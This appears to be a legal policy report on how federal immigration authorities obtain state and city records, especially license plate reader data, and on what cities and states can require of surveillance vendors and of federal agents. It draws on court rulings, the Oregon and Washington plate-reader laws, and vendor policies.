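Delaware resisted longer and lost more completely. In April 2025, ICE's Homeland Security Investigations branch subpoenaed the state's labor department for wage reports from 15 businesses. These reports list employees' names, Social Security numbers and pay. According to Delaware News' *Delaware Leaders Respond to Third Circuit’s Order that the State Comply* (2026), several of the businesses had Spanish-sounding names, and the subpoenas were based on anonymous tips.

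Connolly ordered the state to comply in April 2026. Delaware had argued that disclosure would scare employers out of filing wage reports and paying their taxes, which could bankrupt the state's unemployment fund. Connolly said this didn't pass the "straight-face test", since the fund could cover 91% of a year's expected benefits even if no employer paid. A city arguing that subpoenas for camera data make residents afraid of the police will probably need evidence rather than a general prediction of harm.

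In the more important part of his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Connolly (2026) held that § 1225(d)(4) preempts any Delaware law that prevents compliance with the subpoena, including confidentiality laws. He cited a line of similar decisions, including a 2017 Ninth Circuit ruling on Oregon's prescription database. Oregon had required the Drug Enforcement Administration to get a court order before it could enforce a subpoena for the data, and the Ninth Circuit held that federal drug law preempted this requirement.

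The Oregon decision is a setback for states that release records to immigration agencies only with a judge's approval, as New York and Minnesota do with some driver records. The trial judges who upheld those laws were ruling on challenges to the laws themselves and did not decide whether to enforce a subpoena. A state may be entitled to close ICE's account and refuse its requests, yet still have to answer a subpoena about a particular driver. Section 1225(d)(4) also avoids the main weakness of Section 1373, because it gives officers power over private record holders as well as governments.

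Delaware appealed, but the Third Circuit refused to delay the order, and the state handed over the records on May 28. The court then dismissed the appeal as moot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Dismisses Delaware Appeal in DHS Records Clash* (2026). An appeal is of little use to a city or state that can't get the order paused, because ICE can read the records before the court rules.

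New York City did somewhat better in a dispute over a shelter for migrant men in the Bronx. Starting in August 2025, ICE sent the city four subpoenas for residents' information, and the federal government sued to enforce one that December. *Federal judge rules Mamdani administration must give ICE names of Bronx shelter* (Higgins, 2026) reports that Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for ICE on November 6, 2026, writing that he had "no choice" under the case law. ICE had asked for every resident's name, but Kaplan limited the order to people with serious criminal histories and assigned a special master, a person appointed to assist the court, to identify them.

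More than 1,400 men lived in the shelter at the end of June, and an ICE official had sworn that the agency knew of 12 who had been charged with a serious offense. So the city may have protected most of the shelter's residents even though it lost. On November 10, the mayor's office was still "evaluating next steps", according to Sundaram.

Colorado law stopped state officials from answering an ICE subpoena, at least for a time. Governor Jared Polis wanted state labor department employees to comply with the subpoena, and an employee sued him. In 2025, a Denver state judge barred Polis from ordering them to comply. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that compliance would probably have broken Colorado laws against giving out personal information for immigration enforcement. *Colo. Judge Narrowly Expands ICE Subpoena Block* (Konieczny, 2026) reports that the judge extended the order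 to a new DHS subpoena in April 2026.

The Colorado and Delaware rulings can be reconciled. Polis was trying to comply with the subpoena before a federal court had ordered him to, so the state judge had to decide what Colorado law allowed the governor to do voluntarily. If DHS asks a federal court to enforce the subpoena, Colorado will probably face the same preemption argument that succeeded against Delaware. Colorado's law still has some value because it forces DHS to go to court for records that a cooperative governor would have handed over voluntarily.

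### Grand jury subpoenas

A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges, and federal prosecutors use its subpoenas to collect evidence. These subpoenas are harder to ignore than ICE's own. A recipient who objects has to ask a judge to quash the subpoena and show that it is unreasonable, oppressive or issued mainly for an improper purpose.

Six Minnesota offices did this successfully in June 2026. In January, during a large federal immigration operation in the state, prosecutors had subpoenaed the governor, the attorney general, the mayors of Minneapolis and St. Paul, and two county boards. They demanded a year of records about immigration enforcement, including any that showed a refusal to help. Four days later, US Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Governor Tim Walz demanding that Minnesota repeal its sanctuary policies.

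The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota quashed all six subpoenas. It found that their dominant purpose was to coerce officials into helping with civil immigration enforcement and to punish them for declining. Since the Constitution protects that refusal, the government was investigating legal conduct. The Justice Department offered four examples of suspicious conduct, but two involved city council members whom it hadn't subpoenaed, and it couldn't name any county employee who had obstructed an agent.

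This is a strong precedent against using criminal investigations to change a city's policy, but it protects camera data much less. The evidence of coercion was unusually public, including threats from the president and senior officials, and the subpoenas mostly sought communications and policies. If a grand jury investigating a smuggling ring subpoenaed a week of plate reads for one van, a city would struggle to show that the purpose was improper.

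### Demands served on the vendor

The best-documented disputes have been over jail, wage and shelter records, but the same laws apply to license plate reader data. The main practical difference is that a federal agency can send its demand to the city's vendor, and the city may not know about it.

Flock Safety's *Flock Evidence Request Policy* tells government agencies to email subpoenas to the company, which typically answers valid requests within 10 business days. Flock says it will notify the customer unless the law forbids it or doing so might put someone at immediate risk of death or serious injury. It also says it may challenge demands that are vague, are too broad or lack a legal basis. In an emergency, it may release data without a subpoena.

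According to Flock's policy, only a subpoena in an "official criminal investigation" can compel disclosure. A civil immigration subpoena doesn't seem to qualify, so Flock would have a reason to refuse one. But the subpoena power in § 1225(d)(4) isn't limited to criminal cases, and a company's policy can't narrow it. If ICE took Flock to court, Flock would need a legal objection, and those raised in Denver and Delaware failed.

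A city that learns in time of a federal demand to its vendor can ask the court to let it object. Flock's statement that customers own their data should help the city show an interest in the case. The city's chances depend on its contract, including whether the vendor must notify the city and wait before answering. ICE sometimes instructs subpoena recipients to keep the subpoena secret, but these instructions have no legal effect according to the ACLU's guide, and Nash calls them unlawful. A judge's secrecy order does bind the vendor.

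The best objection to a broad demand for plate data comes from *Peters v. United States* (1988), in which the Ninth Circuit held that immigration officers can't use this subpoena power to issue a "John Doe" subpoena, a blanket demand meant to find unknown targets. Connolly assumed the rule was right but found that it didn't help Delaware, because the subpoena named the 15 businesses under investigation. A city in California or Washington could rely on *Peters* if ICE asked for every car that passed a camera outside a church on Sunday, but not if ICE supplied the plate number of someone it was already looking for.

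The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, may also limit these subpoenas. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's cellphone location records from a phone company. A driver could argue that the same rule applies to a week of plate reads. Plate readers record a car only when it passes one, so this argument is weak in a town with five cameras and stronger in a city with hundreds. A court also might not let a city or a vendor make the argument, because the right at stake is the driver's.

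### Data that federal agencies already have

If a state has already given data to one federal agency, a second agency may be able to get it from the first without subpoenaing or asking the state.

Secure Communities, a federal program that began in 2008, is the main precedent. When local police book someone into jail, they send the person's fingerprints to the FBI, usually through the state, for a criminal record check. Under the program, the FBI sent the prints to DHS, which compared them with its immigration records. ICE could then ask the jail to hold anyone it wanted to deport.

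At first, ICE signed agreements with the states, and many officials thought they could opt out. In 2011, the governors of Illinois, New York and Massachusetts tried to withdraw or refused to join. That August, ICE canceled the agreements and said it had never needed them, because the data was shared between two federal agencies. The states could have avoided this only by not sending fingerprints to the FBI, and so giving up the criminal record checks their police relied on. Their officers could still decline to hold people for ICE, but ICE would know who was in the jail.

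The second Trump administration has sought far more data from the states. According to Stateline, the administration ordered them to hand over data from voter rolls and from programs such as food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Bondi's letter to Walz also demanded Minnesota's records from both programs and access to its voter rolls. States have sued or been sued over all three kinds of records, and the early rulings were based on different federal statutes.

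Medicaid most resembles Secure Communities, because states already send enrollment data to the federal health department to run the program. In June 2025, the department gave several states' data to DHS, and the states had no sharing setting they could turn off to prevent it. Twenty states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria blocked further use of their data for immigration enforcement because the agencies hadn't properly explained the change in policy. In December, after the agencies offered an explanation, he allowed ICE to get basic details such as addresses, birth dates and immigration status, but continued to block the rest. The main authority for the transfer was the immigration statute that requires federal agencies to share the "identity and location" of noncitizens.

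The states had a stronger position on food stamps because they still held most of the records. The Agriculture Department demanded the names, Social Security numbers and addresses of everyone who had applied for or received food stamps since 2020. In October 2025, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction for the states that had sued. The food-stamp statute limits disclosure to purposes such as running the program and enforcing its rules, and she found that the demand probably went beyond those purposes.

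States also keep the voter rolls. The Justice Department sued many states for their complete lists, including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers. It relied mainly on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which lets the attorney general demand election records. Judges dismissed the suits against California and Michigan in early 2026, and the department appealed. The Michigan judge held that the act, which covers records that "come into" an election official's possession, doesn't cover a list the state compiled itself. Some other states gave the department their lists.

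These rulings suggest that a state should object before it sends the data. Chesney could stop a transfer that hadn't happened, but Chhabria had to decide how two federal agencies could use files they already held. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a federal agency has already saved the results of plate searches.

### Deleting data before anyone asks

The only records safe from every instrument in the table are those that nobody collected or that the holder has already deleted. According to Flock's evidence policy, the company permanently deletes plate data at the end of the retention period and can't retrieve it afterward, so even a judicial warrant couldn't produce it.

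A short retention period is also easier to defend in court than most sharing limits. It applies to every car and every agency, so it doesn't discriminate against the federal government. It is an ordinary decision about managing city property, and no general federal law sets how long cities must keep plate reads.

But a city has to delete records on a regular schedule, before anyone asks for them. Once it knows about a demand, it should keep the records until a court has settled the matter, because destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Delaware took almost 14 months to hand over its wage reports after receiving the subpoena. A similar delay wouldn't help a city with a seven-day limit if the demand arrived on day six, because the city should keep the records during the delay.

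An agency can also ask for data to be preserved while it prepares a formal demand. Flock Safety's *Customer Guidance for Preserving and Requesting Flock Data for Public Records Requests* (2025) directs preservation requests to an online platform. Deletion therefore does little to protect someone ICE is already tracking. It mainly stops an agency from reconstructing where a car went last month or last year.

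Flock Safety says the seven-day data retention limit it announced in August 2026 is the default for new law enforcement customers, so a city that signed up earlier should check its own setting. Any data that Flock keeps longer for a numbered case can still be subpoenaed.

The ACLU recommends a 48-hour limit on keeping camera records. By Flock's own figures, roughly 90% of searches take place within a week of the camera recording the car, so a seven-day limit would hinder police fairly little. The remaining searches may include some of the most serious cases, such as a murder discovered two weeks later. With a 48-hour limit, police would lose more of these leads, but more people would be protected from later searches.

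A city can also collect less data. For example, it can keep plate readers away from clinics and immigration lawyers' offices, or save only the plates that match a hotlist. New York similarly doesn't ask applicants for standard licenses about their immigration status, so the DMV has no answers to produce if it is subpoenaed.

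## What cities and states can require of surveillance vendors

Cities also write limits on data sharing into their vendor contracts, because a city's own limits do little if the company that stores its plate reads can share them anyway. A city has a lot of freedom to choose what it buys and on what terms, but much less when it uses a contract to change how a company deals with the federal government.

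### Buyer or regulator

The main precedent comes from the cleanup of Boston Harbor. A federal court had ordered a Massachusetts water agency to do the work, at an estimated cost of $6.1 billion over ten years, and made no allowance for delays from labor disputes. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement with construction unions that included a ten-year promise not to strike, and the agency required every contractor on the project to accept it. An association of nonunion builders sued, arguing that the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and employers, preempted the requirement.

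The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that the labor act displaces state regulation, but that not everything a state does that affects labor is regulation. A state that manages its own property or buys services acts as a proprietor, and it may set terms that a private buyer could set unless Congress has indicated otherwise. The agency's case was stronger because it wanted the job done quickly and cheaply and applied the requirement only to that job.

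Blackmun used a taxi case to explain the difference. Los Angeles had refused to renew a taxi company's operating license unless the company settled a labor dispute, and the Court had ruled against the city. If Los Angeles had instead been paying the company to drive city employees, and a strike had interrupted the service, the city might well have been free to threaten to hire another company.

Seven years earlier, Blackmun had written the opinion that marks the limit of this rule, *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986). Wisconsin would not buy anything for three years from firms that had broken the labor act three times within five years. It blacklisted Gould over violations at out-of-state divisions that the company no longer owned. Wisconsin said it was only deciding how to spend its own money, but conceded that it wanted to deter labor violations.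 The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the blacklist was "tantamount to regulation".

The Massachusetts agency was concerned with how contractors would do the work it was paying for, whereas Wisconsin was punishing conduct unrelated to the goods it bought. By that standard, a city may set conditions on how a vendor handles the city's plate reads, but it has much weaker grounds for objecting if the same vendor sells unrelated software to ICE.

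Both of these cases were about preemption. A city could also face a challenge under intergovernmental immunity, the rule against regulating or discriminating against the federal government, and acting as a proprietor may not be a defense.

### Keeping contractors from working for ICE

Local and state governments have lost three important immunity cases over companies that work for ICE. California had banned private detention facilities, which ICE relied on almost entirely there, partly because another state law stopped local governments from making new detention agreements. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota summarizes in its July ruling, the Ninth Circuit held that the ban would give California control over ICE's detention operations by preventing ICE from hiring the contractors it chose. The court relied partly on a 1956 Supreme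 Court decision that Arkansas couldn't require a builder on a federal project to have a state license.

The King County case is closer to a camera contract, because the county acted through leases of its own property. ICE used to charter deportation flights from Boeing Field, a county airport in Seattle. Charter flights there depend on companies that lease space from the county and provide fuel, landing stairs and parking. In April 2019, UWCHR, the university center that later traced the Border Patrol's plate searches in Washington, was about to publish reports on the flights. The county executive ordered officials to include a ban on serving deportation flights in all future leases. All three companies stopped serving ICE without waiting for new leases, and ICE moved its flights to Yakima at greater cost.

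The Ninth Circuit ruled against the county in *USA v. King County*. Judge Daniel Bress (2024) found that the order broke a 1948 agreement in which the federal government returned the airport to the county but kept a right to use the landing area. He also found that the order violated intergovernmental immunity in two ways. It controlled who could do federal work, as California's ban had, and because only the federal government deports people, it singled out companies that served ICE.

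The county replied that it was behaving like any landlord worried about protests and liability. Bress noted that no court had accepted the proprietor rule as a defense to an immunity claim. He didn't decide whether a court could, because the county failed the Ninth Circuit's test for a proprietor. A government passes that test if it is trying to buy what it needs efficiently, or if its action is narrow enough to suggest that it is solving its own specific problem rather than promoting a general policy. The county had titled its order "Prohibition on immigrant deportations" and written in it that deportations were inconsistent with county values, and it had little evidence of disruption. A rule against any flight that disrupted the airport would have been easier to defend.

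The anti-commandeering rule didn't protect the order either, because the federal government was asking the county to stop preventing private companies from doing business with ICE, not asking county employees to enforce immigration law. Bress compared this to ICE driving detainees on county roads, which doesn't force the county to work for the federal government.

The county decided not to appeal further, according to the Associated Press (2024). It had already revised its order after losing in the trial court, and the ABA Journal reports that the new version restricts the use of the county's own resources to aid the flights. Courts usually uphold limits of that kind. The first Trump administration brought the case in 2020, and the Biden administration defended the result on appeal. A change of president therefore may not make a similar order any safer.

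New Jersey lost the third case. Its 2021 law barred the state, its local governments and private companies from making or renewing contracts for immigration detention. CoreCivic, which ran a detention center in Elizabeth, wanted to renew its contract with ICE and sued. New Jersey argued that the law regulated only sellers, not ICE. In *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025), two of the three Third Circuit judges rejected this argument as too formal. Only the federal government buys immigration detention, so a ban on selling it had the same effect as a ban on buying it. Judge Stephanos Bibas warned that on New Jersey's logic, all fifty states could forbid companies to build weapons for the military. The ruling affected only the ban on private contracts, as the ACLU of New Jersey pointed out, so the state can still bar its counties from contracting for immigration detention.

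Bibas called the holding narrow. It covers a ban on contracts in a market where the federal government is the only possible customer. Plate readers have a wider market, since thousands of police departments buy them. The court also left open whether states may impose neutral conditions on federal contractors, and cited a Ninth Circuit ruling that applied a state minimum wage to detainees working in a private detention center. A rule that every company must encrypt its plate data looks more like a minimum wage law than New Jersey's ban.

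### Three clauses for a camera contract

Suppose a city is about to renew its plate-reader contract, and members of the council propose three new clauses.

A city's contract can bar the vendor from disclosing the city's data without the city's consent. This clause is legally safe because it covers records that the city pays the vendor to keep, and a private company would want the same promise from a firm that stored its files. The vendor can still sell ICE anything else, so the city isn't deciding who may do federal work. The clause should cover all outsiders without naming ICE, which makes it harder for federal lawyers to argue that the city singled the agency out. It won't override a judicial warrant or a subpoena that a court has enforced.

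Another clause bars the vendor from selling any service to immigration authorities. It closely resembles King County's order and would probably fail, because it covers products unrelated to the city's cameras and singles out one customer for its federal job. The city could point out that the clause binds a single firm and ICE could hire a competitor, whereas King County's order left ICE with no company to serve its flights at Boeing Field. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the city is controlling federal operations, but not to the discrimination claim, because the Ninth Circuit held in its 2019 California ruling that immunity has no exception for small burdens that fall only on the federal government.

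The last proposal is a boycott, under which the city won't buy from any firm that serves immigration authorities. Its legality is doubtful. The best argument for it is that the city is only taking its business elsewhere, as a private customer could, without giving the vendor orders. In *Gould*, the U.S. Supreme Court left room for labor concerns to influence some state purchases. Wisconsin was also interfering with a detailed federal system for handling labor violations, and there's no obvious equivalent system for companies that sell surveillance tools.

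But Wisconsin lost even though the firms on its blacklist could still do business elsewhere, and Massachusetts lost when it restricted buying from companies that did business with Burma. Even if no federal statute preempts the boycott, federal lawyers can argue that the city treats federal contractors worse than other bidders because of whom they work for. The city would then need a court to accept the proprietor defense in an immunity case for the first time. It would also have to show that it was solving a problem of its own, which is difficult if council members denounced deportations at the public hearing. In its opinion against King County, the court cited the county's press conference and press release.

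A boycott could also backfire. If Flock is right that every other major plate-reader company has a DHS contract, the city's only remaining major bidder would be Flock, the company behind the Border Patrol pilot program.

A city can address much of the same worry by asking every bidder whether it combines customers' plate reads with a product it sells to others, and rejecting any bidder that can't keep the city's records separate. Motorola, whose plate data ICE agents search through a phone app, would have to show that the city's reads stay out of that app. This requirement concerns how the vendor would perform the contract, so it fits *Boston Harbor* much better than a blacklist does.

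### Ownership, audits, deletion and penalties

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1516* (2026), which took effect on March 31, requires police agencies to include certain terms in new plate-reader contracts and sets other rules for agencies and vendors. The ACLU's *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) is a draft ordinance that a city council could adopt.

| Subject | Oregon law | ACLU model |
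|---|---|---|
| Control of the data | The police agency owns it, and the vendor may not use it against the agency's policies or the law | The vendor needs the city's express permission to share specific data |
| Outside requests | The vendor must send all of them to the agency | The requester must name a camera or small area and a period of up to 48 hours |
| Audits | Monthly, plus a quarterly list of searches made for other agencies | No regular audit |
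| Deletion | After 30 days, unless the data relates to a court case or ongoing criminal investigation | After 48 hours, with exceptions such as evidence of a listed offense |
| Penalty | The vendor may be liable for misuse or improper release | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000, plus legal fees |

The term on outside requests could matter most in a dispute with ICE. Flock normally takes subpoenas itself. Under Oregon's terms, requests must be "directed exclusively to the law enforcement agency" that owns the data, even if they come as subpoenas or warrants, so the agency learns of a demand while it can still object. But a contract can't cancel the vendor's duties under federal law. If ICE took the vendor to court over a subpoena, Oregon's rule would probably fail for the same reason Delaware's confidentiality laws did.

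Oregon also requires "end-to-end encryption" but doesn't define the term, so the protection could be very strong or nearly meaningless. In the strict sense, only the police agency would hold the keys, so a vendor that received a subpoena couldn't produce anything readable. But the software that reads the plates usually runs on the vendor's own servers, and it can't read an image that the vendor can't decrypt. Ky Fireside, a member of the working group on the bill, told the Oregon Capital Chronicle that vendors might try to get around the requirement because the law doesn't define it (*A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*). A city that wants the strict version should state in its contract that only the police agency holds the keys.

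A vendor's general promise to pay damages may be worth little, because a city may struggle to prove what it lost when the vendor improperly shared its license plate reader data. A contract can instead set a fixed payment for each improper disclosure, though courts generally enforce such a payment only if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a punishment.

One weakness of the ACLU's draft is that it lets the city share data with any "government entity located within the State", which could arguably include an ICE field office. A separate rule limits sharing to a list of purposes, such as finding stolen cars and investigating felonies, and civil immigration enforcement isn't on the list. A city that adopted the first rule without the second might unintentionally allow data sharing with ICE for immigration enforcement.

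Oregon lets agencies keep their existing contracts until they expire but applies its limits on use and retention immediately. This leaves weaker contract terms in place for a while but avoids the Contract Clause dispute that Virginia started when it voided existing agreements with ICE. Under the ACLU model, a city must promptly amend or end inconsistent contracts "to the extent permitted by law".

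### State laws that bind the vendor directly

Usually only the city that signed a contract can sue the vendor for breaking it, and the city may not want to sue a company it depends on. A state can pass a law that lets drivers sue. Oregon's law bars plate-reader vendors from accessing, disclosing, selling, sharing or otherwise using police agencies' plate data, except to provide technical support the agency has approved or to carry out required audits. If a vendor breaks this rule intentionally or with gross negligence, the person whose data it misused can sue for damages.

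Ordinary carelessness isn't enough for a claim, so a driver might not have one if a badly designed setting exposed the data by mistake. Fireside also doubted that many people could find lawyers to take these cases. A driver would first have to learn about the disclosure, and the evidence may come from the vendor, which prepares the audits. Oregon does require the police agency to publish each audit within two days or have the vendor do so. Fireside said that members of the public had found every misuse it knew of, through records requests and similar checks. In Eugene, local authorities confirmed that a camera had been switched on without the city's consent.

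When Oregon regulates vendors this way, it acts as a lawmaker, so it can't rely on *Boston Harbor*. It probably doesn't need to, because the ban on disclosure applies to every buyer and doesn't mention ICE, and a vendor can still sell federal agencies its cameras and software. Oregon's rules on sharing between agencies are more open to legal challenge. Its own police departments can let each other search their data continuously, while federal agencies and other states' police can get only the data relevant to a particular purpose. The FBI could argue that it does the same work as the Oregon State Police but is treated worse. Oregon would answer that it may decide how its own agencies share their records, which is the view the Minnesota court took of that state's driver files.

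Washington passed its first statewide plate-reader law in the same month. The Washington State Legislature's *Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026), also called SB 6002 or the Driver Privacy Act, passed the Senate 39 to 10 and the House 84 to 10. According to the American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Washington Enacts the Driver Privacy Act*, the law limits plate readers to purposes such as investigating felonies and finding missing people, and explicitly bans their use for immigration enforcement. The law caps data retention at 21 days, which the ACLU of Washington called a compromise.

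The law also requires a warrant to obtain plate data from private vendors, so a Washington police department can't get around its own limits by buying records. A warrant rule would be much harder to enforce against ICE's subpoenas, given the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Oregon's prescription database.

The two states differ on what the public can see. Oregon keeps the plate data confidential but publishes audits. Washington created a new public-records exemption for plate data, according to *Closing the Blinds*, an article from MRSC, which advises the state's local governments. The exemption protects drivers, since without it anyone could request a record of where their car had been. But it could also make it harder for reporters and residents to find the kind of misuse that Fireside described.

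Neither state is doing anything very unusual. Government Technology's *Washington State Is Poised to Rein in License Plate Readers* reports that at least 23 other states had already regulated plate readers. Flock didn't treat Oregon's law as a threat. Its *What Does Oregon Senate Bill 1516 Mean for ALPR Use in Oregon?* (2026) describes the law as the result of negotiations that included technology providers and the police. Rules like these can benefit a vendor by reassuring cities that might otherwise take their cameras down.

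### Private cameras and data brokers

A city's contract binds only the company that signed it, and only for the cameras and data it covers. It doesn't apply to a plate reader that Home Depot has put in its own parking lot, or to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Digital Recognition Network, which Motorola owns, gets many of its plate reads from cameras on vehicles that repossession companies drive around looking for cars. Those vehicles may pass through a city that has never bought a plate reader.

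State plate-reader laws often cover only the police and their vendors, leaving much of the private market in plate data unregulated. Oregon's Senate Bill 1516 allows police to request plate data from private companies if they use it for a permitted purpose. Washington's warrant rule is stricter, but limiting what local police may buy doesn't stop a broker from selling the same records to ICE.

A state could regulate the brokers, for example by requiring everyone who collects plate reads to delete them within a few days. This general rule would cover records that city contracts can't. It would also have a good chance of surviving an immunity claim, because it would treat ICE like every other buyer. A ban on selling plate data only to immigration agencies would have the same problem as King County's order.

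Brokers can also raise a First Amendment objection, which a city doesn't face when it limits the use of its own records. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for drug marketing. The Court objected that the law restricted particular speakers and a particular purpose while allowing many other uses of the same information. Arkansas banned most private plate readers in 2013, and Digital Recognition Network sued, arguing that photographing plates in public is protected speech. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2015 without ruling on that argument, because the officials it had sued didn't enforce the ban. The question is still open, but *Sorrell* is another reason to write a law that covers every buyer.

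### What Congress could override

Congress could override these limits more easily by regulating vendors than by giving orders to cities. Vendors are private actors, so a law regulating them could pass the *Murphy* test, which Section 1373 has trouble passing. For example, Congress could allow any plate-reader company to give its customers' data to federal law enforcement, regardless of state law or the company's contracts.

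Such a law would override Oregon's ban on disclosure. It could also override a city's no-disclosure clause, because *Boston Harbor* protects a government's purchasing terms only where Congress hasn't indicated otherwise. The city could still delete its data sooner, store it on its own servers, or take the cameras down, and the anti-commandeering rule would protect those choices from a direct federal order.

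Congress hadn't passed a statute like this when the Third Circuit ruled against New Jersey, and the judges disagreed about whether that mattered. Judge Thomas Ambro wrote in dissent that Congress could protect private detention contracts if it wanted to, and that courts shouldn't do that for it by guessing when a state has interfered too much. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, states would have more room to regulate federal contractors until Congress acted. A city's ban on vendors serving ICE could still be struck down as discrimination, which Ambro accepted as a separate limit.

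A federal law about AI could also block state limits on plate readers without mentioning them. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local laws that regulate AI or automated decision systems, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Oregon defines plate readers as cameras "combined with computer algorithms" that turn images into data. If the ban had become law, a vendor could have argued that Oregon's limits regulated an AI system and that the state could no longer enforce them.

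President Trump returned to the idea in a December 2025 executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws, and told White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt many of them. The order can't displace a state law by itself. He also told the advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. An exception like that in a federal statute would probably protect camera contracts and limits on police searches. It would help Oregon's drivers less, because the law that lets them sue a vendor regulates private companies.

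## Whether a state or city can restrict federal agents' own surveillance

A city can close its accounts and rewrite its vendor contract, but federal agents will still bring their own phones, cameras and drones. San Francisco and other cities have banned their own departments from using face recognition. No court appears to have ruled on whether a city or state can extend such a ban to federal agents. The closest rulings, from 2026, concern laws that required federal agents to remove their masks or show identification.

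### Masks and badges

California passed two of these laws on September 20, 2025. The No Secret Police Act barred officers from covering their faces on duty, with some exceptions. The No Vigilantes Act required officers out of uniform to display their agency and a name or badge number during planned arrests and crowd control. A willful violation was a misdemeanor. An agency could protect its officers from prosecution by posting a written policy that required the same identification.

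The Justice Department sued that November. On February 9, 2026, Judge Christina Snyder blocked the mask ban because it didn't apply equally to all officers in the state and so discriminated against federal ones. She let the identification rule stand, since the government hadn't shown that it would interfere with federal operations or take control of them. After her ruling, it seemed that California could easily fix the mask ban by extending it to all officers.

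The Ninth Circuit's April 22 decision suggests that this fix wouldn't work. In *United States of America v. State of California*, Judge Mark Bennett (2026) wrote that Snyder had "asked the wrong question" about the identification rule. The degree of interference matters when a state regulates a federal contractor, but any interference is too much when it regulates the federal government itself. California's rule explicitly covered federal officers and governed how they carried out arrests, so it was probably void.

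According to Fortune (2026), California's lawyers argued that the law treated all law enforcement officers equally. That is a good answer to a claim of discrimination, but the bar on direct regulation applies even if a state regulates its own police the same way. California also wanted the court to consider how federal immigration enforcement affected public safety, but Bennett replied, "We decline to do so," as quoted in Lassen News' *9th Circuit blocks California limits on anonymous immigration agents*.

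The ruling blocks the rule only during the appeal, but the panel was unanimous and included an Obama appointee. *Appeals Court Blocks ICE ID Requirement* (McMorris, 2026) reported that both California laws were still on hold in mid-October. Judges elsewhere have blocked similar laws, according to ILRC.

| Place | What the law required of federal officers | Penalty | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | No masks, and identification | Misdemeanor | Blocked June 30 |
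| Philadelphia | No masks, and identification on officers and their vehicles | Civil penalties | Blocked July 2 |
| New York | No masks, and identification | Up to 15 days in jail, then up to a year for repeat offenses | Blocked August 3 |

The Philadelphia ruling suggests that a city can't save a law like this by replacing the criminal penalty with a fine. In Virginia, the judge relied on evidence that people had threatened and assaulted federal officers and published their personal details, and that the law would interfere with undercover and surveillance work. Under Bennett's reasoning, the government wouldn't have needed that evidence. The Fourth Circuit has left Virginia's law blocked. Suits over similar laws in New Jersey, Connecticut and Milwaukee are pending.

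### Applying the rulings to face scans

A state law that barred all law enforcement officers from using face recognition on the street would probably fail for the same reason as California's identification rule. Immigration agents have to identify the people they stop, and the law would restrict how they do it.

A state law that let federal agents scan faces only with a warrant, or only if they deleted the images within a day, would have the same problem. The Ninth Circuit makes no exception for small burdens, and it treats a direct regulation as void even if it is no stricter than the federal government's own rules. Bennett cited a 2010 decision against the California city of Arcata, which had tried to stop military recruiters from approaching minors.

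He did leave some room for "general rules" about things any citizen might do, such as how to turn at a street corner. A state could try to use this exception by barring everyone from scanning a stranger's face without consent. Such a law would be easier to defend than one aimed at police, but it probably still wouldn't stop a federal agent on duty. A traffic rule affects an agent's work only incidentally, whereas a consent rule could stop the agent from identifying a suspect. Maryland's driver's license requirement also applied to everyone, and the Supreme Court still threw out the mail-truck driver's conviction.

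The same reasoning applies to drones. A state can make its own police get a warrant before flying one over a backyard, but it can't impose that rule on the Border Patrol. A city can refuse to let federal drones take off from its parks, though the Federal Aviation Administration controls the airspace above the parks.

States have more freedom to regulate the companies that supply the software. After the ACLU sued Clearview under Illinois's biometric privacy law, the company agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses nationwide. The settlement still allowed it to sell to federal agencies. A state law banning those sales would face the same objections that defeated King County's order on deportation flights.

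Congress could require federal agents to follow state privacy law, as it has required federal facilities to follow some state pollution rules. Without such a statute, a state's ban on face recognition can restrict its own police but not ICE.

### Letting people sue over illegal conduct

The Illinois Bivens Act, enacted in December 2025, lets people seek damages, including punitive damages, from officers who violate their constitutional rights during civil immigration enforcement. It gives people a way to enforce existing constitutional rules rather than setting new rules for federal agents. The act is named after a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents over an illegal search. The Court has since made such suits very difficult to bring under federal law.

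The Fourth Amendment already binds federal agents, so Illinois can argue that it is adding a remedy, not a restriction. This is a much better argument than California had for its identification rule. The argument is weaker where the act covers violations of the Illinois Constitution, which explicitly protects people from "invasions of privacy" and is read more broadly by Illinois courts than the federal Constitution. If an agent had to pay damages for a face scan that only the state constitution forbade, Illinois would in effect be imposing its own rules on federal agents.

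The federal government sued over the act, and on August 19, 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the case. According to ILRC, the judge reasoned that the threat of personal liability could affect how immigration officers do their jobs, even though nobody had yet sued an officer under the act. The judge hasn't decided whether the act is valid.

### Public land and buildings

States and cities have had more success restricting the use of their own property. In February 2026, New Jersey's governor barred federal immigration officers from nonpublic areas of state property unless they had a judicial warrant. The order also prohibited them from using state property as a staging area, processing location or base for civil immigration enforcement. In January, Washtenaw County, Michigan, passed a resolution barring federal immigration officers from county property unless they had a judicial warrant.

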